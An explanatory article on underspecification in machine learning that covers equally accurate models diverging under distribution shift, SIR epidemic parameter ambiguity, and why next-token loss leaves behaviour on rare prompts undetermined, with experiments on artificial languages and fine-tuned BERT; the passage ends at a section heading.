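# Underspecification: equally accurate models that diverge under distribution shift

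## What underspecification is

A procedure for building machine-learning models is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the computer read the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) set out the definition that most later work uses and argued that underspecification is a key reason why models that pass their tests behave badly in use.

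### Training, validation and shift

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a model might take a photograph of a mole and return the probability that the mole is cancerous. Its builders collect photographs of moles diagnosed by biopsy, then adjust the parameters until the model's answers match the diagnoses. They measure the mismatch with a loss, a number that is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one, and they train the model by lowering the average loss.

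A low loss on the training photographs proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. The builders therefore set aside a random portion of the photographs at the start and score the finished model on those. This is called held-out validation, and the score is the held-out loss, or held-out accuracy if it counts right answers. Because the split is random, both portions come from the same distribution, meaning they have roughly the same mix of patients, clinics and cameras. The held-out loss is therefore a good estimate of how the model will do on new photographs of the same kind.

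The training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It consists of the architecture (the general form of the function), the data, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the random choices along the way, and the validation at the end. Parameters usually start at random values, and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. A single number, the random seed, fixes these choices. A training run is one full execution of the pipeline, and it yields one model. A second run that differs only in its seed yields a model with different parameters.

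Developers often train large models in two stages, each with its own random choices. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is a shorter round on narrower data. A language model, for instance, first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which fine-tuning may then turn into a chatbot or a classifier of film reviews.

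Someone will eventually use the mole program on photographs from a new camera, or on patients with a skin type that was rare in the training set. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the inputs used for training and validation and the inputs a model receives later. For a language model, the extreme case is an unprecedented prompt, which has zero or negligible probability under the distribution of its training text. A stress test is an evaluation designed to reveal a property that held-out loss does not measure. For example, one could score the mole program only on pictures from the new camera.

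### The near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues state the idea with a few symbols. Let F be the function class, meaning all the functions that the model could compute under some setting of its parameters. Let P be the distribution of the training data, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when the function f gives the answer f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. The risk of f is its average loss over P:

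R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Held-out loss estimates this quantity. The pipeline searches F for a function with low risk, and validation checks that the search succeeded. The near-optimal set, written F*, holds all the functions that the pipeline could return and whose risk is practically equal to the best. With a small tolerance ε to make "practically equal" exact, its members satisfy

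R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε

where R_min is the lowest risk that the pipeline can reach. The pipeline is underspecified when F* has many distinct members. It returns one of them, and nothing in the validation step favours that one over the rest.

The choice of ε should reflect how precisely the held-out set measures error. Suppose the mole program errs on 10% of photographs and the builders held out 10,000. Chance moves the measured error by about 0.3 percentage points, so they have no good grounds for preferring a model at 10.0% to one at 10.2%. A bigger held-out set shrinks this margin, but it does not necessarily shrink F* to a single function, because two functions can have exactly the same risk under P and differ only on inputs that P never produces. Statisticians use the term non-identifiability when even unlimited data would leave two different models tied, which also happens with language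 models.

A large near-optimal set is harmless if its members agree on every input that matters. It becomes a problem when the model is used on inputs from another distribution Q and the risk R_Q(f) varies widely across F*. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The builders of the mole program want it to work with any camera, but their pipeline enforces accuracy only on one mix of cameras. F* may well contain a model that works with all cameras, but the pipeline may return a different one.

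Inductive bias is everything in a pipeline, other than fit to the data, that makes it favour some solutions over others. The architecture and the optimizer both contribute to it. When inductive bias leaves several equally accurate solutions open, the random seed, and sometimes even the hardware, determines which one training produces.

### Structural failures are different

Some models fail under distribution shift because the training data and the intended use are mismatched, so the best-scoring model has to rely on a misleading cue. This kind of failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural, has nothing to do with ties. They give the example of surgical ink, which dermatologists sometimes use to mark the skin around a lesion that worries them. In a collection of photographs of such lesions, ink is correlated with cancer. If the ink carries information about the diagnosis beyond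 what the lesion itself shows, any function that ignores it has a higher held-out loss, so every function in F* relies on ink. In a clinic where nobody marks the skin, every model from this pipeline will miss cancers, however many times the pipeline is run.

In a different version of the example, the colour of a mole and the shape of its outline are each enough to make the diagnosis in the training photographs, so a model can use either and get the same held-out loss. The new camera distorts colour but not outlines, so models that rely on colour fail while those that rely on outline keep working. A model can both score well on held-out data and work with the new camera, but the training pipeline doesn't select for models that do both.

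Training runs that differ only in the seed can help distinguish the two explanations. The resulting models should share the defect if the failure is structural, and diverge if it comes from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues designed their experiments on medical, image and text models to test for this divergence. Divergence is strong evidence of underspecification because the structure was the same in every run. Agreement is weaker evidence of a structural failure because changing the seed explores only part of F*. If the inductive bias pulls every run towards colour, all the models will fail on the new camera even though an equally good outline model exists. A pipeline can also have both problems.

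The distinction also matters for repair. Removing a structural failure by making the model ignore ink lowers its held-out score. An added requirement can address underspecification without lowering that score, because some member of F* may already satisfy it.

### A case small enough to calculate: the early epidemic

Nobody can write out the near-optimal set of a large neural network. D'Amour and colleagues therefore begin with a model that has two parameters, the SIR model of epidemics. It divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. An infectious person infects b others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. With S and I for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, the model reads

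dS/dt = −b S I

dI/dt = b S I − I/D

At the start of an outbreak S is close to 1, so the second equation simplifies to dI/dt = (b − 1/D) I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D, and early case counts determine that rate but not b and D separately. If the rate is 0.4 a day, with cases doubling every 1.7 days, then b − 1/D = 0.4. A disease with b = 0.5 and D = 10 satisfies this equation, and so does one with b = 0.9 and D = 2.

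What happens later depends on another combination, the product b × D. This is the basic reproduction number R0, the number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. Infections peak when each case replaces itself exactly once, which happens when S has fallen to 1/R0. To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 S). Integrating from the start, where S is about 1 and I about 0, gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R0. Putting in S = 1/R0 yields

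peak share infectious = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the same result and tabulates peaks of 15%, 30% and 53% for R0 of 2, 3 and 6. He also gives the equation for the share of the population that ever catches the disease. For the two diseases above, the formulas give:

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| b (new infections per case per day) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
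| D (days infectious) | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, b − 1/D | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R0, b × D | 5 | 1.8 |
| Infectious at the peak | 48% | 12% |
| Ever infected | 99% | 73% |

In a city of a million people, one forecast has about 478,000 people infectious at once and the other about 118,000. A hospital planner with four weeks of warning would want to know which forecast is right, but couldn't tell from the early curve because it is the same for both.

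In terms of the definition, F is the set of curves that the SIR model can produce, the early counts are the training data, and F* contains every pair of b and D with b − 1/D near 0.4. The rest of the epidemic corresponds to the shifted distribution. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The predicted peak depended on the initial guess for D. When D is several days long, a small change in it barely changes 1/D, so gradient descent makes nearly all of its correction through b and leaves D close to its starting value.

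Even the choice of notation can have the same effect. If fitting starts from b = 0.4 and D = 5, growth is 0.2 a day, which is too slow for the data. When the programmer has written the model in terms of D, as above, small gradient steps end near b = 0.6 and D = 5, with R0 = 3 and a peak of 30%. When the programmer has written the same model in terms of the recovery rate, 1/D, the steps raise b and lower the recovery rate by equal amounts, ending at b = 0.5 and D = 10, with R0 = 5 and a peak of 48%. Both versions fit the data perfectly. The notation creates an inductive bias that a forecaster would probably not think to report.

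### Why more of the same data barely helps

More case counts from the same early phase narrow the estimate of the growth rate, for example to between 0.39 and 0.41, but give almost no further information about which values of b and D along the line b − 1/D = 0.4 are correct. The curves eventually separate because the shorter disease has to infect more people to keep up the same growth, and so uses up susceptible people faster. But the gap stays tiny for a long time. If the two outbreaks start level, their curves differ by about a third of one percent when 0.1% of the population is infectious and by about 3.5% when 1% is, and real daily counts fluctuate by more than that.

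Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, measured the effect in simulation. They generated an epidemic in a population of ten million with a true R0 of 3, added random noise to the daily infections, and fitted the model to the noisy record a thousand times. Each record ran to about the peak, by which time over half the population had caught the disease. The estimates of b and the recovery rate still lay close to a line along which both increase and their difference barely changes. Along that line, the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. Only one pair of parameters would fit noise-free data, so statisticians call the ambiguity practical rather than structural (a different use of "structural" from the one above), though the distinction matters little to a forecaster.

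Other kinds of data are more useful. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) reports that early new-case counts give limited information for separating transmission from recovery, and that estimating recovery parameters requires observation windows that extend later into the epidemic. By then the forecast has lost much of its value. In principle, early counts of recoveries would also work, since the ratio of recovered to infectious people depends on D. However, Platt, Parida and Zalloua (2021), in *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics*, warn that uneven testing and under-reporting badly distort these counts.

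Outside knowledge of D is the easier remedy, and the one D'Amour and colleagues point to. Rearranging b − 1/D = 0.4 gives R0 = 1 + 0.4 D. If doctors who follow individual patients find that people stay infectious for two to three days, then R0 lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the peak between 12% and 19%. That finding removes the ten-day disease from F*, which no amount of early case data could do.

Epidemiologists faced this problem during the West African Ebola epidemic. In *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, Weitz and Dushoff (2014) showed that models with very different amounts of transmission from the dead, for instance at funerals, fitted the early case curves equally well but implied different values of R0 and different benefits from safe burial. Interviews provided the useful constraint, since contact tracing of 701 patients was consistent with post-death transmission causing 10 to 30%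 of cases.

The same ambiguity affected early estimates of R0 for COVID-19. In *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020) compared seven analyses that appeared between 23 and 26 January 2020. Most relied on similar case reports from China, yet their estimates of R0 ranged from 1.5 to 5.47. The estimates differed partly because the analyses had to assume a generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, and the assumed values ranged from 6 to 14 days. The implied growth rates also differed, so the ambiguity between b and D explains only some of the spread.

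### Earlier forms of the idea

Statisticians knew the general problem long before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. He noted that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a regression, and that many of the resulting equations typically come within 1% of the lowest error but imply that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from new random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman was concerned with what this meant for explanation. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that an analyst facing many equally good models could not determine which one generated the data.

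Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, moved the concern from explanations to individual predictions. They define predictive multiplicity as models of nearly equal accuracy giving conflicting predictions for the same people. They tested for it in the COMPAS data, records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but reversed its predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one model with that level of accuracy disagreed with the best model.

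Marx and colleagues, however, count conflicts on the training data, where the models' accuracy limits how often they can disagree. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the share of conflicts cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For example, two mole classifiers that each misclassify 1% of the held-out photographs can disagree on at most 2% of them. Those error rates do not limit how often the classifiers disagree on photographs from a new camera.

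## What next-token loss leaves undetermined

Like the mole classifiers, language models with equal held-out scores can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and the formula for their training loss shows where.

### The loss as a sum over prefixes

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The loss of a model q at each position is −ln q(x | c), where q(x | c) is the probability it gave to the token x that follows the prefix c. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over the training text.

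To see what the average depends on, group the positions by prefix. Let w(c) be the share of positions in the training distribution that have the prefix c, and let p(x | c) be the true probability that x comes next. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ_c w(c) × [−Σ_x p(x | c) ln q(x | c)]

Adding and subtracting ln p(x | c) splits the bracket into two sums:

−Σ_x p(x | c) ln p(x | c) + Σ_x p(x | c) ln [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

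The left-hand sum is the entropy H(c). It is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can do anything about that. The right-hand sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true continuation and the predicted one. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely after some prefix, and a model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the KL divergence is 0.51, and the expected loss at that position is their sum, 1.20. Over all prefixes,

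L(q) = Σ_c w(c) × [H(c) + KL(c)]

Only KL(c) depends on the model, and w(c) multiplies it. A prefix with w(c) = 0 therefore adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model predicts after it. The training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation for such a prefix, since p(x | c) would be zero divided by zero, but the model still returns an answer when given that prefix. Two models that match on every prefix of positive probability and differ on all the others have the same expected loss, and more data from the same distribution will never distinguish them.

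The formula also limits a model's average error on any class of prefixes. If the model's loss is within ε of the minimum and the class has total weight w, the average KL divergence inside the class is at most ε/w, because no other prefix can contribute a negative amount. With ε = 0.01 nats, the average divergence is at most 0.02 nats for prefixes that make up half of all positions, so the model has to be nearly right on them. For prefixes that make up a billionth of positions, the limit is ten million nats, which is too large to constrain the model in practice.

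*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that when a model approximately minimises next-token loss, no recurrent network of bounded size can distinguish a window of several tokens of its output from the training text. But the result covers only prefixes from the training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts.

### Prompts with almost no probability

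Web text contains typing errors, program logs and nonsense, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. But prompts with very small probabilities have almost no effect on the mean loss. Suppose a class of prompts accounts for one in a billion positions, and two models' losses differ there by 10 nats. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the other gives it about 0.00004. If their losses are the same everywhere else, their mean losses differ by only 10 × 0.000000001, or 0.00000001 nats.

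A test set of 100 million tokens contains on average 0.1 such positions. About nine test sets in ten contain none, and on those the two models could have identical scores. Even when a test set does contain one, the developers are unlikely to notice the difference. If losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, chance moves the mean over 100 million tokens by about 0.0003 nats, some 30,000 times the expected difference. Scoring both models on the same text cancels much of this noise, but relevant positions would still be too rare. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain about 10,000 of them, so a model could well learn the right answers, but the held-out loss wouldn't show whether it had.

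Averaging can hide a mistake within a single text too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy a string of bits. It proves, for a wide class of Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), that a model able to copy one endless string with complete certainty must fail to copy other strings, even as its mean loss on them approaches zero. The proof flips one bit of a very long string. The flip barely changes the model's output, so the model reproduces the original bit and makes one mistake, and the loss from that mistake is averaged over the whole string. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the probability of correctly copying a final 1 after a run of zeros collapsed as the run grew, even as the mean loss on that string approached the loss on an all-zero string. Gemma's curves were noisy, partly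 because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

Measuring loss on unusual prompts is of limited help, because a model with higher loss can still answer more of them correctly. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to report whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saved it every 100 steps, and scored each saved version. On new strings of the training lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss nearly always meant better answers. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses because it was confident even when wrong, and confident errors add heavily to the loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) also warns that loss can predict later performance poorly, and proposes measuring coverage instead, which is the probability a model places on high-quality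 responses.

### Three kinds of non-identifiability

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language model research should concentrate on what happens after the test loss reaches its minimum, since many different models share that minimum. They distinguish three forms of this non-identifiability.

Functional non-identifiability concerns prefixes that have zero probability. A model can assign any next-token probabilities after these prefixes without changing its distribution over whole texts, so that distribution doesn't determine them.

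Their new term, ε-non-identifiability, covers the case where KL divergence is near zero. A property of the true distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution q lacks it even though the KL divergence between p and q is at most ε. With infinite data and a perfect optimizer, the minimum would be unique, but a model with slightly higher loss may differ from the ideal in an important way. The distributions within ε of p correspond to the near-optimal set of D'Amour and colleagues, except that q can be any distribution, whether or not a training pipeline could return it.

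Parameter non-identifiability means that models with different parameters can compute the same function. In a simple network, for instance, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves every output unchanged. Such models give the same answer to every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the training data, and only further training can make their answers differ. The epidemic model written with D and with 1/D is another example. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. Training the larger network led to a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

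Models can differ even more in their internal workings than in their outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between their predictions but very dissimilar internal representations.

### The experiment on a's and b's

To demonstrate the functional kind, Reizinger and colleagues needed a language in which some prompts have a probability of exactly zero. They chose strings of the form a^n b^n, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define it:

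- the numbers of a's and b's are equal;
- an a never follows a b.

A prompt like abaa breaks the second rule, that all a's come before any b's. No string in the language begins that way, so the loss does not constrain what the model predicts next. A model could still follow the first rule, that the numbers of a's and b's match, by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues call this behavior "rule extrapolation" and measured how often it happened.

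In one study, researchers trained small Transformers on strings of up to 256 letters and tested them on every possible prompt of eight letters. Across 20 random seeds, the models completed the impossible prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time on average. Individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%, so the seed alone made a large difference.

Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7% with a chance level of zero, the score of untrained models. A model that always stopped immediately would be a stricter baseline. Of the 256 prompts, 251 have no legal completion, and 69 of those already contain four a's and four b's, so this model would score 27%. The trained models did better, but not overwhelmingly.

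The next models were deliberately steered with an additional training loss on impossible prompts. For one group, the completions left one letter too many of one kind. For another, they made the numbers of each kind equal. The additional loss applied only to the completions, so the models never learned to produce the prompts.

| Training | Held-out loss | Equal-number rule kept on impossible prompts |
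|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Steered against the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Steered towards the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

No run steered against the rule kept it, and the runs steered towards it ranged from 63% to 100%. The models steered towards the rule had slightly lower losses than the others, by more than the spread between their runs, perhaps because the extra examples also helped them to count. The ordinary models and those steered against the rule had practically the same loss, within each other's spread, but the ordinary models kept the rule 43.7% of the time and the others 0%.

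The steered models show that this architecture can produce both behaviours at the same loss. They don't show that ordinary training would ever produce a model that always breaks the rule, since it took extra data to get one. The range over the 20 ordinary seeds is better evidence about that, as is a test on English grammar in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). In this test, models turn statements into questions, so "The boy will call the girl who has left" becomes "Will the boy call the girl who has left?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give the same answer on every training sentence, but different answers on sentences like "The boy who has left will call". All 79 Transformers in the study were trained without steering and had perfect accuracy on the training distribution, yet on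 sentences where the rules differ they fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

### Other architectures and languages

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with five architectures and six artificial languages. Besides Transformers and a simple linear model, they trained LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory), xLSTMs (a recent extension) and Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running state. One of the added languages consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. There the test prompts begin with a closing round bracket, which nothing can repair, and the question is whether the model still pairs and nests the square ones. The linear model failed to learn the languages at all. The others, over five seeds each, gave these averages:

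| | a^n b^n: test loss | a^n b^n: rule kept on impossible prompts | Brackets: test loss | Brackets: rule kept on impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.266 | 54% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.277 | 64% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% | 0.273 | 69% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.273 | 98% |

One can calculate the irreducible loss for a^n b^n. There are 128 strings of up to 256 letters, and a perfect model cannot predict only which one it has been given. If the strings are equally likely, the minimum loss is ln 128, or 4.85 nats per string. This averages 0.0189 nats over 257 positions, including the blanks that pad short strings. The LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba models therefore reach the minimum to three decimals, and all four architectures followed both rules on every ordinary prompt. On impossible prompts, they followed the equal-number rule between 30% and 66% of the time,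 and the Transformer did best despite having the highest loss.

The bracket results are clearest for the LSTM and the Transformer, because Mamba and the xLSTM also broke the rule on about 30% of ordinary prompts. The LSTM kept the rule on 96% of ordinary prompts and 54% of impossible ones, while the Transformer kept it on 97% and 98%.

The Transformer did worse than the LSTM, however, on a language whose strings must contain an even number of a's. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 0.277 and 0.276, but the Transformer completed only 39% of ordinary prompts correctly, against 93% for the LSTM. The rule constrains only where a string may end, so breaking it affects few positions and barely changes the average loss, which can therefore hide failures on common prompts as well as rare ones.

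The ranking also depends on how the experimenters extract answers. The figures above come from always taking the most probable next token. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. Each accuracy figure is the highest reached during training and each loss is the lowest, so the two may come from different points in training. Mészáros and colleagues also acknowledge that these languages are very different from English.

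### In-context learning

A more practical example is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Einstein was", a capable model continues with a nationality. Reizinger and colleagues proved that low loss alone does not guarantee this ability.

The argument starts from a theorem by Xie and colleagues (2022) about an idealised corpus. Each document has a hidden topic, or concept, and a random process that depends on the concept generates its tokens. A prompt consists of n question-answer pairs, separated by delimiters, followed by a test question. Xie and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches the corpus distribution p exactly will answer the test question correctly once n is large enough.

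Reizinger and colleagues then construct a distribution q that fails. It equals p everywhere except in the last step after a prompt with exactly this structure. There, let a₁ be the probability that p gives to the best answer and a₂ the probability of the runner-up. In q the best answer gets

(a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2

and the runner-up gets

(a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2

for some tiny δ. If p gave them 90% and 5%, q gives each about 47.5%, with the wrong answer just ahead. A model that always picks the most probable token now answers incorrectly.

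The change is very cheap because prompts of this kind hardly ever occur in the corpus. A separator has to appear at exactly the right place n times over, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially. The KL divergence between p and q is at most

ln[2/(1 − δ)] × kⁿ

where k is a number below 1 that limits how likely a separator is at any one step. With k = 0.1 and ten examples, the limit is about 0.00000000007 nats. For any ε, however small, there is therefore a number of examples beyond which such a q exists within ε of p.

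Low loss alone therefore does not imply in-context learning, even with infinite data, and a theory that assumes a perfect fit to p does not automatically apply to a nearly perfect one. This logical result is very little evidence about trained models. The proof constructs q by hand, with an exception that applies to prompts with n examples but not to shorter ones. It doesn't show that any neural network computes q or that gradient descent would find it, and it gives no reason why training should favour such an exception. Reizinger and colleagues note that small Transformers with imperfect loss do learn in context, and attribute this to the models' inductive biases.

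*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) limits its claim to prompts from the training distribution, where low loss constrains the answers. It leaves prompts outside that distribution to future work, so it does not contradict the finding that equally accurate models can diverge under distribution shift.

### Do shared weights close the gap?

The obvious objection is that a language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, rather than a table with a separate entry for each prefix. A Transformer that has learned to count a's in aaaabbbb will probably use the same machinery on abaa, and making it count in only one case would take extra effort. On this view, the counterexamples are mathematically correct but irrelevant, because no realistic model can change its behaviour on rare prompts without also changing it on common ones.

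Much of this is right. Shared weights are presumably why the Transformers extrapolated the bracket rule 98% of the time even though the loss didn't reward it. But the link between rare and common prompts is an inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the optimizer and the data. The loss doesn't determine whether this link leads to the right answer. The steered models and the 79 Transformers that split between two grammar rules also had shared weights.

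Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a continuity theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* for a class of Transformers that includes most modern language models. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough fraction of their other tokens, the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities for both. This fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt. In tests on existing language models, changing one symbol in a run of 190 zeros never changed the predicted next symbol.

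A model therefore tends to answer a prompt that never occurred in training the way it answers similar prompts that did. But "similar" here means having mostly the same tokens in the same places, and such prompts can have different correct answers. Pasten and colleagues point out that no single Transformer of this type can learn to continue both an endless run of zeros and the sequence 1010010001..., where each gap is one zero longer than the last. The ones eventually become so sparse that the model must treat the second sequence like the first, and it therefore makes a mistake on at least one of them.

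Next-token training can also lead a model to merge states that allow the same next tokens. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined models trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Across five architectures, the models separated two board positions less well when both allowed the same legal next moves, perhaps because next-token prediction gave them little immediate reason to distinguish the two.

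A more hopeful version of the objection is that training may favour the simplest rule that fits, which is usually the right one. Mészáros and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of how an ideal predictor should answer impossible prompts. The predictor considers every computable explanation of the training data, weights each by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for it, and averages their predictions. In Solomonoff's classical theory of this kind, the initial weights stop mattering as data accumulate. For impossible prompts they always matter, because many explanations fit the data perfectly and no further data can eliminate them, so even an ideal reasoner needs an inductive bias. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) links the problem to the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite record of someone's sums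 can establish that the person was adding and not following another rule that agrees with addition so far. Its models were near-perfect at arithmetic within the training distribution, but their accuracy collapsed outside it.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the simplest rule can be the wrong one. Suppose a model has to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and trains on all strings of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings may be shorter than a general procedure for counting, and it fits the data perfectly, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. Preferring short rules is sound within the training distribution, because the fewer bits a rule takes to write down, the tighter the bound on its error. If the list is shorter, it therefore gets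 the tighter bound, but that bound doesn't cover the longer strings, which lie outside the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues tested this on models that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out their steps. In one experiment, an intermediate result always equaled the final answer during training. The model was capable of calculating the final answer, but it could also copy the intermediate result, and either method gave 100% accuracy on held-out expressions. When the model was tested on expressions where the two values differed, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and the model copied the intermediate result in 92.7% of cases.

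The training data influence which rule a model learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models trained with a small vocabulary, in which particular tokens always played particular roles, failed when those roles were reversed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary handled the reversal. A richer corpus may therefore make a model more likely to learn the general rule, though this result comes from a small artificial task.

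When several solutions fit the training data equally well, a designer can also guarantee some of the model's behavior on other data by restricting what it reads. In the recursive version of the arithmetic model, the model solves each subproblem in a fresh context that hides the surrounding steps. Yang and colleagues proved that if such a model answers a subproblem correctly in training, it answers it correctly inside any larger problem, because its input is the same. This model scored 87.3% when the coincidence was broken. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as any in training, it scored 99.3%, against 24.5% for the model that read everything. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems, and accuracy fell to 76.4% on calculations more than five times the training length, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

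## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT that differ on syntax

Researchers who train models on artificial languages usually choose the data so that two rules fit it equally well. Ordinary data might not have this ambiguity. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this on English sentence pairs that nobody had designed to be ambiguous. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies had almost the same held-out accuracy, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

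The pretrained model was BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. It learned mainly by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of each gap. BERT is much smaller than current models, but other researchers have since analyzed the same 100 models to find out how they differ.

### Earlier results on artificial tasks

Three studies from 2018 had already found that the seed can determine how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained LSTMs to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from that symbol's own output alphabet. The training sequences had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. Across 50 seeds, every model scored above 99.7% on new sequences of this kind, but scores on sequences of 11 to 15 symbols ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%.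 The model with the lowest score on long sequences scored 98.55% on sequences with repeated symbols, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 across all 50 runs. The results depended on the seed even though Weber and colleagues had used unusual inputs to choose some of the training settings.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, asked whether networks can chain skills they have already learned. They used eight lookup tables, each of which turns any three-bit string into another, and trained 50,000 recurrent networks on the single tables and on all 64 ways of applying one table after another. For each combination they held back two inputs. Most networks mastered the inputs they trained on, yet they averaged 19.6% on the held-back inputs, and only 0.75% of networks scored above 90%. A thousand new runs from one of the best initialisations did no better than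 a thousand from one of the worst, so the high scores were not due to starting weights and probably came from the order of the training examples.

The third study used the two question-forming rules that later divided the 79 Transformers. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 100 networks of each of six recurrent architectures on each of two small fragments of English. Five of the architectures got over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On sentences where the rules disagree, one architecture chose the first auxiliary verb nearly every time and another strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary, so architecture alone sometimes determined which rule a network followed. Within the other architectures, runs often varied widely. Most of the LSTMs with attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier words) moved the first auxiliary,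 but one was almost perfectly correct.

### Natural language inference

The BERT experiment used a task called natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

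The training data came from MNLI, a collection of 433,000 such pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of English text, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Crowdworkers then wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The training portion includes only five of the ten kinds of text, and McCoy, Min and Linzen measured held-out accuracy on 9,815 pairs from the same five. When annotators relabelled a sample of the pairs, individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so BERT's score of about 84% is good.

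### The HANS stress test

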